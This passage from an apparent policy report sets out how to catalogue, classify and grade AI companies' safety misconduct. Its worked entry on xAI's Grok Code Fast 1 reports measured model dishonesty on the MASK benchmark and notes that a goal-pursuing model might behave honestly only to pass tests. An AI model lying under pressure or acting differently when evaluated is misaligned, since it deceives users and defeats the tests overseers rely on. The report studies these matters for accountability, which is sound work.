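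The European rules also cover more models. The Act's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the AI Office can extend them to smaller models that pose a systemic risk. In May 2026, CSIS found about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above California's.

Article 73 of the AI Act separately covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or essential services. It applies to the provider of the finished system, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority that supervises the market, generally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes.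 This addresses part of the gap that LaRoche identified in the American laws.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone citing Article 73 against a company therefore has to check which rules were in force on the date of the incident.

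### What Congress might change

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to models before release, according to CSIS. Companies that take part may tell officials a good deal about their testing.

A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a national framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it in Congress. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft would go further than SB 53 by requiring an independent third party to assess developers.

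Such a law could add to the public record by requiring assessments that reveal decisions companies now keep to themselves, particularly if the assessors had to publish their findings. But if Congress treated SB 53's publication rules as regulation of model development, companies could lose the legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks. SB 53 already allows California to let companies follow federal reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Those companies might then send their incident reports to the federal government instead of the state.

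### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What the public sees | Is a company decision without harm covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: incident reports | Any of four critical safety incidents, three of which require actual harm | California's Office of Emergency Services; another authority if lives are in immediate danger | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No. The deception clause requires no harm, but it concerns what the model did |
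| SB 53: internal-use summaries | An assessment of catastrophic risk; usually due every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Only if the company mentions the decision in its summary |
| SB 53: frameworks and transparency reports | A new or changed framework; the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | The documents, with some redactions | Yes, if a large developer breaks its framework |
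| New York: RAISE | A safety incident | New York State | A safety framework, possibly redacted | Partly, through the duties to adopt and publish a framework |
| Illinois: SB 315 | A safety incident | State of Illinois | A safety framework, possibly redacted | Partly, through the framework and outside evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A safety framework, possibly summarised or redacted | Partly, through commitments on risk assessment and mitigation |
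| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | A national market authority | No routine publication of reports | No |

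## How should an entry be written, classified and graded?

An entry in a conduct catalogue needs more detail than an incident report under SB 53, which does not have to mention any company decision. The compiler is accusing a named company, so readers must be able to check the accusation.

The OECD has worked on the similar problem of how to report AI harms. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria that four existing systems used to describe AI systems, incidents or faulty products. They kept 29, mostly those that appeared in at least three of the four systems, and made only seven mandatory. A short list of mandatory criteria is worth copying because it lets people report an event even if they know little about it.

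The criteria themselves are less useful for recording conduct. The OECD lists a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the AI system's connection to the incident among the mandatory ones. When Ferrant released its model on 12 May with the tests half finished, nobody had been hurt, so only the description would have had a definite answer. None of the eight groups of criteria covers which rule a company broke.

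### Nine fields

| Field | What to write | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The company that made the decision, and the role of any partner | Blaming a developer for a partner's decision |
| Date of conduct | The day or period of the decision, or the deadline the company missed | Judging the company by a rule that was not in force |
| Date it became known | When the company, the people affected and the public each found out | Hiding a delay, or presenting old conduct as new |
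| What was done | One or two sentences of fact, without motives | Presenting an opinion as a fact |
| Standard | The exact rule, its version and any exceptions | Accusing a company without a rule, or omitting the part that helps it |
| Sources | Each source, the fact it supports and a saved copy | Counting one source several times, or losing the evidence when a page changes |
| Company reply | The company's own words and their date, or the date on which the compiler asked | Publishing only one side, or misstating the defence |
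| Current status | Alleged, disputed, admitted, officially confirmed or withdrawn, with the date of the last check | Leaving readers with an outdated account |
| Corrections | Each change to the entry, with its date and reason | Rewriting an accusation without telling anyone |

An entry should describe what was done in terms the company itself could accept. "Ferrant rushed out a dangerous model" fails because it adds a motive and a judgement, and Ferrant could dispute both.

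Saved copies matter because a document's printed date does not always identify its version. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, xAI edited the model card for Grok 4 on 21 or 22 August 2025. The company removed a statement that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model's hacking abilities, but kept the claim that outside testing had found those abilities weaker than a human professional's. xAI did not announce the edit, and the card still listed 20 August as its last update.

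Before publishing, the compiler should send the company the factual claims, the rule and a specific question, and set a fixed time to answer. Ten working days seems reasonable, or less if people are still in danger. The question should leave out any detail that only a confidential source could have known. The company can correct facts but cannot veto the entry. If it replies late, the compiler adds the reply and dates it separately. Anyone the entry names should get the same chance to respond.

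An entry needs separate fields for status and corrections. A court ruling can change the status of an entry that was accurate when it appeared, whereas a correction means that the compiler got something wrong. Gallagher, for example, writes that xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but xAI's limit applied to dishonesty. An editor who had made this slip would change "honesty" to "dishonesty" and log the old wording, the date and the reason. If an accusation turns out to be false, the editor should remove it but keep the entry's number and a note of the withdrawal, so that anyone who follows an old link learns what happened.

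### Kinds of conduct

Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's cases into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. This is a useful start because the categories need different remedies. Clearer wording helps against evasion but doesn't stop a company from ignoring a rule that is already clear. However, two editors could easily disagree about which category a case belongs in. Gallagher puts OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex under evading and xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 under ignoring, although both companies gave reasons for their actions. "Evading" also implies an intention that a compiler can seldom prove.

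Editors are more likely to agree if they ask whether the company offered a reading of the rule under which it had complied. OpenAI did, when it wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. xAI instead argued that its model's score was not worrying and didn't mention the limit. The definitions below give Gallagher's three kinds more neutral names and add five more kinds. They apply only to conduct that has passed the test for inclusion, so each entry also needs a standard that the company fell short of.

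| Kind | An entry belongs here if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed reading (evading) | The company acted against the apparent meaning of a written rule and argues that the rule allowed it | OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Unexplained departure (ignoring) | The company acted against a written rule and has offered no reading under which it complied | xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 |
| Improper change (changing) | The company broke its own procedure for changing a rule, kept advertising a rule it had withdrawn, or changed a rule to excuse something it had already done | Invented: Ferrant deletes its promise about tests on 13 May |
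| Late or missing safety report | The company published a safety document after it was due, or never | xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card |
| Misleading statement | The company stated a specific fact about safety that was false, or left out something essential, at the time | Invented: Ferrant's head of product tells the board that the testers are satisfied |
| Security lapse | The company failed to keep outsiders out of its models, systems or data, or failed to keep a model inside its test environment | OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack |
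| Retaliation | The company punished someone for raising a safety concern, or threatened to | OpenAI's former exit agreements |
| Late notice of an incident | The company knew of an incident and told those affected, or the authorities, later than the standard required | OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach |

Some of these kinds need careful wording. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, but the update is dated 20 August, three months late. This counts as a late safety report, but a plan is a weaker commitment than a promise, so the entry should quote what xAI wrote.

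Wei and Heim distinguish safety measures, which protect outsiders from an AI system, from security measures, which protect the system from outsiders. An entry on a security lapse should record which kind of measure failed. It should also leave out technical details that would help an attacker, since Wei and Heim note that sharing information about vulnerabilities carries risks.

A lapse does not necessarily make an earlier reassurance misleading. In August 2025, xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Stein-Perlman points out that, on the same day, the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with its chatbot. Publishing them would be a security lapse, but it doesn't disprove xAI's claim, because conversations are not model information.

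Many cases will fit several kinds. If a case contains decisions made at different times, the compiler should write separate, linked entries. The Medicare case needs one entry for OpenAI's failure to contain its agent in June and another for the weeks it waited before telling Australia. If a single decision fits several kinds, the editor chooses the one with the firmest standard. From firmest to least firm, the standards are law, the company's own commitment, its public statements and accepted practice. If a large developer released a frontier model in 2026 without any safety report, breaking both SB 53 and its own framework, the main kind would be a missing report, because the law is the firmer standard, and the departure from the framework would become a tag. If the standards are equally firm, the editor chooses the kind nearer the top of the table. Only the main kind counts towards totals,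 so that no decision is counted twice.

The compilers should test these definitions on difficult cases before using them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases, and found that the criteria depended on the definitions underneath them. For a conduct catalogue, two editors could classify the same 40 past cases without consulting each other. The percentage on which they agree makes them look better than they are, because some matches happen by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

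(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the editors agree on 32 of the 40 cases (80%) and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's two expert reviewers reached only 0.31 on a similar scale when they rated the severity of harm.

Asking editors for facts instead of overall judgements can raise agreement. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *The MASK Benchmark*, which introduced MASK, the honesty test that xAI used. A language model was unreliable at judging directly whether another model's statement matched its belief, so they had it extract the position taken in each answer and used an ordinary program to compare the two positions. Editors can similarly answer "Did the company cite an exception?", and the definitions then determine the entry's kind.

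### How strong is the evidence?

| Grade | Best evidence for the claim |
|---|---|
| A | An official finding, or an admission by the company |
| B | Authentic documents, such as a system card or internal emails |
| C | A named witness with direct knowledge, preferably under oath |
| D | Several independent unnamed sources whose identities the journalist or compiler knows |
| E | A single unnamed source |

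Each claim in an entry gets its own grade, and most entries contain at least two claims: that the company did something, and that doing it fell short of the standard. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the factual claim gets an A because it comes from OpenAI's account of its monitoring. The claim that OpenAI breached its framework gets a B because it depends on the framework's wording and OpenAI denies it. California's unproven allegations against OpenAI get the grade of whatever evidence supports them.

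Some unnamed sources are easier to check than others. Wei and Heim divide people who report incidents into open, confidential and anonymous, depending on who knows their identity. A compiler can ask a confidential source how they know something and whether anyone else saw it, but can't question an anonymous tipster who leaves no way to reply. The compiler should treat such a tip as a lead until a document or another source supports it.

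Extra sources raise a grade only if they are independent. In 2025, The Information reported that xAI had broken its safety policy with its coding model. The article cited company documents and credited AI Lab Watch with pointing out the violation, so a compiler who already had those documents should not count the article as a second piece of evidence.

### How serious is the conduct?

| Level | Test |
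|---|---|
| Minor | Outsiders received safety information late, incomplete or not at all, but the company followed every other requirement |
| Substantial | The company lacked or overrode a required safeguard, test, limit or channel for raising concerns, but no known serious harm followed |
| Severe | The conduct contributed to death, serious injury, major damage or a break-in to somebody else's systems |

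Three levels are probably enough, given how poorly even experts agree on severity. Because the levels depend partly on outcomes, luck affects them. Ferrant's release would be graded severe if the patient received the overdose but only substantial if the pharmacist noticed it, although Ferrant made the same decision in both cases. Editors would probably disagree much more if they had to estimate what might have happened instead. A sentence beside the level can explain how dangerous the missing safeguard made the model.

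The scales for evidence and seriousness should stay separate because averaging them would give similar, middling scores to cases that need opposite responses. If a company admits that it published a system card a week late, readers should believe it and not worry much. If one unnamed source alleges that a company hid a death, readers should not believe it yet, but somebody should investigate urgently.

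OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in its news monitor, illustrates the difference. Former xAI employees reportedly criticised the company for weakening safety measures with Elon Musk's encouragement. The entry links this to more than a million sexualised images, some involving minors. The alleged harm is severe, but the claim about the company's decision rests on former employees' accounts, and a conduct entry would also need xAI's response. The evidence about Grok Code Fast 1 is much stronger, although the conduct was much less harmful.

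A merged score would also be misleading when an entry changes. If a court confirmed an old allegation, the score would rise as though the conduct had become worse, when only the evidence had improved.

### A complete entry: Grok Code Fast 1

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above its own limit of 50%. To judge whether this was a breach, a compiler needs to know what the rate measures.

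MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own apparent beliefs when it has a reason to lie. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model also gets the same question in neutral terms. If it consistently answers "no" to the neutral question but tells the tourist "yes", the answer to the tourist counts as a lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies, nor do answers where the model has no consistent belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of case, including some that ask the model to invent statistics or to stand by an earlier falsehood.

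The score therefore means that the model lied in 71.9% of cases designed to tempt it to lie, not that it lied that often in ordinary conversation. This is still high compared with the ten models in a table by Ren and colleagues, where the worst was xAI's older Grok 2, at 63%.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the result. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, they agreed with the automated scoring 86.4% of the time. If xAI's test had the same error rate, and every error had wrongly added a lie, the true rate of lying would still be about 58%.

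The limit comes from xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025). xAI's criterion for deploying a model was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Stein-Perlman stresses that this sentence has no condition about a model's abilities or intended use.

Gallagher says xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. But xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) argues only that the score raised no serious concerns in a model for coding. It also acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat, and gives this as the reason xAI repeated most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. The difference affects the classification, because a company that claims a rule didn't apply is interpreting the rule.

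xAI has a better defence, which it did not use in the model card. At the end of the framework, it allowed that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A coding model might be one of those types. However, xAI's example was a model with hacking abilities that it would release to certain trusted parties, and it made Grok Code Fast 1 generally available. The model card contains no comparison of benefits with risks either. If xAI confirmed that it had relied on this passage, the editor should reclassify the entry as a disputed reading.

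The date of conduct also needs care. In its 28 August announcement, *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), xAI wrote that it had quietly released the model "last week" under the codename "sonic". That earlier release could have come before the date on the framework. The framework was certainly in place by the public launch, so the entry should use 28 August.

The conduct was substantial by the test above because xAI exceeded a limit it had set for releases. It is less clear how much danger this created. Stein-Perlman, who accuses xAI of the breach, thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, since such a model might behave honestly to pass. xAI suggested that its safety training had contributed to the high score by teaching the model to answer any request that had no clearly prohibited purpose. The score may therefore mostly reflect a willingness to follow misleading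 instructions. Gallagher, however, argues that the risk of losing control is greater for models that act by themselves, as coding models often do.

xAI's rule has since changed. xAI (2025) kept the limit in a framework of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. From January 2026, releasing a model above the limit could therefore have been illegal if xAI counted as a large developer. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has no MASK limit and relies on a broader judgement of whether risks are acceptable. Later scores may not be comparable anyway, because xAI used a modified version of the test for xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

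The finished entry has the nine fields, the classification and both grades:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | xAI |
| Date of conduct | 28 August 2025, after a quiet release the previous week |
| Date it became known | 28 August 2025, when xAI's announcement linked to the model card; Stein-Perlman pointed out the conflict about two weeks after xAI published the framework |
| What was done | xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 after measuring a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK |
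| Standard | xAI's own commitment, in its framework of 20 August 2025: a rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The framework also allows that benefits may outweigh a benchmark's risks for some types of release |
| Kind | Unexplained departure |
| Evidence | A for the release and the score, which xAI published; B for the breach, which rests on xAI's documents |
| Seriousness | Substantial: xAI exceeded a limit on release, but there is no known harm, and the limit's value as a safeguard is disputed |
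| Sources | xAI's framework for the limit; xAI's model card for the score and the company's reasons; xAI's announcement for the dates |
| Company reply | In the model card, xAI wrote that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant and that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It had not replied to Stein-Perlman's post a week after publication |
| Current status | Alleged, with no known official finding. xAI's framework of June 2026 has no MASK limit. Last checked December 2026 |
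| Corrections | None |

The compiler should also look into a possible related case. Three weeks later, xAI published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) for a general-purpose model, so the argument about coding could not apply. The model's dishonesty rate was 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. The framework does not specify which mode has to meet the limit, so xAI could argue that the model passed.

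xAI found that telling the model to answer truthfully reduced the rates to 21% and 54%. It wrote in one part of the card that it had put such an instruction in place, and in another that the prompt it deployed had no explicit instruction against deception. In its August framework, it had written that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. Before adding a second entry, the compiler should ask xAI which instructions the released model received, because the answer could show either a misleading statement or just a badly edited document.

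## Can such a record be used to compare companies?

The entry on Grok Code Fast 1 exists only because xAI published a numerical limit and then a score above it. xAI had no safety framework in July 2024, when Stein-Perlman opened AI Lab Watch's integrity page. When a reader asked how much the page's short section on Google DeepMind meant, Stein-Perlman replied in the discussion under *New page* that it meant only a bit. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI and Anthropic talked more about safety and made more commitments, which was good but led to more integrity incidents. Stein-Perlman knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety, and warned readers not to conclude that xAI was trustworthy.

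In any conduct catalogue, the number of entries about a company depends not only on how often it misbehaves, but also on how much it has promised and how easily outsiders can tell when it breaks a promise. Stein-Perlman dropped the idea of comparing the companies for lack of confidence in such broad judgments, and also cautioned that it is easy to make too much of the length of a section.

### Four breaches against two

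In an invented example, Company A has broken 4 of its 40 checkable promises and Company B has broken 2 of its 5. B broke 40% of its promises and A only 10%, but counting breaches alone would make A look twice as bad.

A catalogue contains only the breaches that somebody notices. Suppose company A publishes detailed system cards and incident reports, so outsiders notice three-quarters of its breaches, while company B publishes very little, and outsiders notice a tenth of its breaches.

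| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable promises | 40 | 5 |
| Promises broken | 4 | 2 |
| Share of promises broken | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | 75% | 10% |
| Entries to expect in a catalogue | 3 | 0.2 |
| Apparent share of promises broken | 7.5% | 4% |

B breaks its promises four times as often as A, but a catalogue would on average contain fifteen times as many entries about A. A still looks worse when the entries are divided by the number of promises, at 7.5% against 4% for B. If outsiders notice each breach independently, there is an 81% chance that the catalogue has no entries about B.

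A compiler who knew the chances of detection could correct for them by dividing 3 by 0.75 and 0.2 by 0.1, which gives the true numbers, 4 and 2. Nobody knows these chances for real companies. They also vary with the kind of breach. Anyone can see on release day that a system card is missing, but outsiders may never learn that a company skipped an internal test. OpenAI's breaches are probably among the easiest to notice, because Musk's lawsuit and the conditions on its restructuring made so many documents public.

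The number of promises is also an unreliable basis for comparison. If Company A added 40 promises that it was almost certain to keep, its share of broken promises would fall from 10% to 5% without any change in its conduct.

### What scorecards measure instead

Scorecards avoid some of these problems because they apply the same questions to every company, but they tend to have the opposite bias. A company that publishes nothing usually does well in a catalogue, because nobody can show that it did anything wrong, but badly on a scorecard, where it needs evidence of good conduct to earn points.

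In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. An early scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The scores used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

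The researchers gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence that a company had acted, whether it had failed to act or had acted without saying so. Apple's score therefore does not mean that it broke 87% of its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Apple had also signed at least ten months after everyone else.

A point did not always show that a company had kept its word, either. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

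The totals also depend on how the researchers divided the commitments. They split public reporting into seven indicators but rewards for reporting security flaws into only two, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much. Protecting model weights from theft, which may matter more than either, had three indicators. The average score on that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. (The study's results section gives the average as 22.9%, which cannot be right, because none of the other five companies met all three indicators.) Some of the eleven may have had good security and a good reason not to describe it.

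The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. If each awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would have agreed on half by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51. That is only moderate agreement for yes-or-no questions. The researchers blamed the disagreement mainly on the vague wording of the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 covers much more than broken promises. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains and include safety benchmarks, military work, whistleblowing policies and plans for extreme risks. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six results.

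Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The score gap between companies with the same grade can be large. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were 0.01 apart.

The institute has no fixed rule for missing information, so each expert has to decide how to interpret a company's silence. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also surveyed the companies, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. The five companies that answered took the top five places. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh.

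Answering the survey can't explain much of the ranking by itself, because it is only one of 37 indicators. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Judging by the published letter grades, the top four would stay in the same order if the institute dropped its information-sharing domain. But disclosure affects the other domains too, since experts can't give a company credit for a test it hasn't disclosed. In the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute attributed the gap between the three leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

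The choice of experts also matters. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode AI, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether any expert was unusually harsh on one company.

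A third scorecard covers only the content of companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

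Meta scored 21% in these ratings and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch had given Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers explain that Meta's framework described possible threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also give credit for safety research and system cards, so a company's rank can differ between two scorecards without either being wrong.

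A framework scores zero on any criterion it doesn't mention, but a company with no framework gets no score. Cohere, which published a weak framework, is therefore at the bottom of the table, while Mistral, which promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not, isn't in the table. The ratings also don't test whether companies do what they have written, and the researchers warn that the ratings may overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and ignores them. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

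| | What it measures | Who scores | Effect of missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct catalogue | Known cases of falling short of a standard | The compilers | No entry |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept their White House commitments | Two researchers, with the team settling disagreements | A zero |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six domains | Seven outside experts | Each expert decides |
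| Stelling and colleagues | The contents of safety frameworks | Four researchers | A zero for a missing criterion, but no score for a missing framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three scorecards. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, and all three scorecards reward companies for publishing a lot.

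### A comparison that a catalogue can support

A catalogue can compare companies fairly on a narrow question if each company had the same duty and outsiders could spot any company's failure equally easily. For example, a compiler could ask whether each company published a safety report by the day it released each frontier model in 2026. SB 53 imposes that duty on every frontier developer, and both the release and the report are public. The compiler would still need to know which models were above the law's computing threshold, and companies seldom disclose this.

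The result should include the cases that the compiler could not settle. Suppose a company released ten models, published six reports on time and one late, and the compiler could not tell whether the other three models needed a report. The company met its duty for six of the ten models if all three needed one, and for nine if none did. The result is therefore "between 60% and 90%", and the compiler shouldn't rank this company above or below another whose range overlaps with it.

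A zero in the White House study could mean either a failure or a lack of evidence. In this form, the study would show that Apple kept between 13% and 100% of its commitments, and OpenAI between 83% and 100%. The study is good evidence that OpenAI told the public more than Apple did, but it can't show that OpenAI kept more of its commitments.

### The dossier against Anthropic

Some critics compare companies without scoring them. In November 2025 one critic published a long online dossier arguing that people should not trust Anthropic's leaders. It collected alleged broken promises, changes to the company's safety policy, its former non-disparagement agreements and its lobbying on AI laws. The critic wrote it mainly for people who worked at Anthropic or were thinking of joining.

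Another commentator, who held about two-thirds of their wealth in OpenAI shares, agreed that somebody should collect this evidence but objected to how the dossier used it. The objection had two main parts. First, a critic should name a standard of behaviour and compare other organisations against it. Calling a company untrustworthy means little unless readers know whether it is being compared with other AI developers, companies in general or an ideal. Second, a critic should consider whether the company's leaders had deceived anyone or just changed their minds, as leaders sometimes must.

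The commentator also found it hard to tell the dossier's evidence from its inferences. One example was the claim that Anthropic had become about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but they might devote very different amounts of staff, computing power and executive time to this, and the dossier did not give those figures. The commentator would have preferred a few well-supported cases in which Anthropic had violated a clear standard, but conceded that asking for this makes criticism harder.

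Many accusations don't require a comparison between companies. If Anthropic broke a promise, it can be judged against that promise, whether or not OpenAI behaves worse. Anthropic also attracted staff by presenting itself as unusually careful about safety, so it is fair to judge the company by that claim. Someone deciding whether to work there needs to know whether its leaders keep their word, which a ranking of AI companies would not show.

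A sincere change of mind also only partly excuses a company for breaking a promise, because other people should be able to rely on a promise after circumstances change. The company can still tell those people in advance and explain why. Whoever compiles the record can check whether it did so without knowing anyone's motives. An accusation of deceit is separate and requires evidence that the leaders knew a statement was false, or never meant to keep a promise, when they made it.

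Defenders of the dossier also argued that although each incident may have an innocent explanation, a reader should ask what sort of company would need so many such explanations. This is reasonable if the incidents are a fair sample. They are not if the critic searched harder for bad news about one company than about the others, or left out the promises that the company kept.

One of the dossier's central cases shows why the wording of a promise matters. The dossier alleged that Anthropic's leaders had given people, including early investors, the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did advance it. But some employees reportedly remembered the idea as a priority at the time, not an explicit commitment. Without a text or a recording, a compiler can't tell whether Anthropic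 broke a promise, changed a plan or was misunderstood. The dossier's writer also removed a quotation attributed to an employee on this point after learning that it was someone else's recollection of a conversation.

Such a dossier should also include the company's side. Anthropic's critics accused it of trying to kill SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. An Anthropic employee denied this in the discussion and said the company had proposed replacing a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could. The employee also claimed to have private information that contradicted much of the dossier, but readers could not assess it.

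The objection is therefore right about some claims and not others. We don't need a comparison to say that Anthropic broke a particular rule on a particular date, but we do need one to say that it is less trustworthy than its competitors or that its conduct is unusual. For example, someone who read only about Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause might think the company had done something exceptional, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. That doesn't excuse Anthropic, but it does suggest that the cause is partly the competition between the companies, as Anthropic itself argued, and not only the character of its leaders.

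### Do records discourage promises?

A company that wants fewer entries in a catalogue can behave better or promise less. Suppose Company A withdraws 20 of its 40 promises, including the 4 it keeps breaking. The next year it has no breaches, although its conduct hasn't changed. Readers who rank companies by counting entries would be rewarding A for withdrawing promises.

Several companies have made commitments that are harder to check. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to Stelling and colleagues. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework in August left those thresholds out. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of large general-purpose models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before.

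None of this shows that public criticism was the cause. Some of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause tied their new commitments to what competitors do, which suggests commercial pressure. xAI may have dropped its thresholds because its model had passed them, whether or not anyone was keeping a record. Legal risk could have the same effect as bad publicity. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

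Scorecards create the opposite incentive, because a company can lose marks for deleting a promise. Stelling and colleagues, for instance, gave lower scores to "we may consider" than to "we will". SB 53 also requires large developers to promise something, though it lets them publish a weak framework.

Compilers can reduce the incentive further by recording withdrawn promises next to breaches, with the old and new wording and the date of the change. If each company's page also showed how many checkable promises it had in force, readers would see that Company A removed 20 of them at the start of its clean year.

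## Does publishing misconduct change how companies behave?

A company can respond to a public record by promising less or by behaving better. The best evidence that publicity improves behaviour comes from American workplaces, where a 2009 change in government policy created something close to an experiment.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009 it adopted a nationwide policy of sending press releases about large fines to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied whether the press releases made other employers safer.

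OSHA generally issued a press release naming an employer only if the fines reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. Because this meant OSHA named the worst offenders, comparing all named employers with all unnamed ones would have been misleading. Johnson instead looked at workplaces fined just above or just below the cutoff, and compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each group. Employers did not know about the cutoff, so they could not try to stay below it, and a workplace with a $41,000 fine was probably much like one with a $39,000 fine.

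OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) estimated that passing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. Workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km then averaged 0.45 fewer violations at inspections over the next three years. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations. Similar workplaces averaged 2.36 violations without a press release, so a press release cut violations by 73%.

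Johnson found no effect at made-up cutoffs and no improvement in other sectors, which makes coincidence unlikely. Serious accidents also fell among the neighbours, though this is less certain because such accidents are rare. There is only suggestive evidence that the named employers themselves improved.

In the published paper, Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft's estimate was 40 or more, but it counted only workplaces within 5 km. In later slides, Johnson (2022) reported improvements up to 50 km away, which probably explains much of the difference. The exact number is less reliable than the finding that neighbouring workplaces improved.

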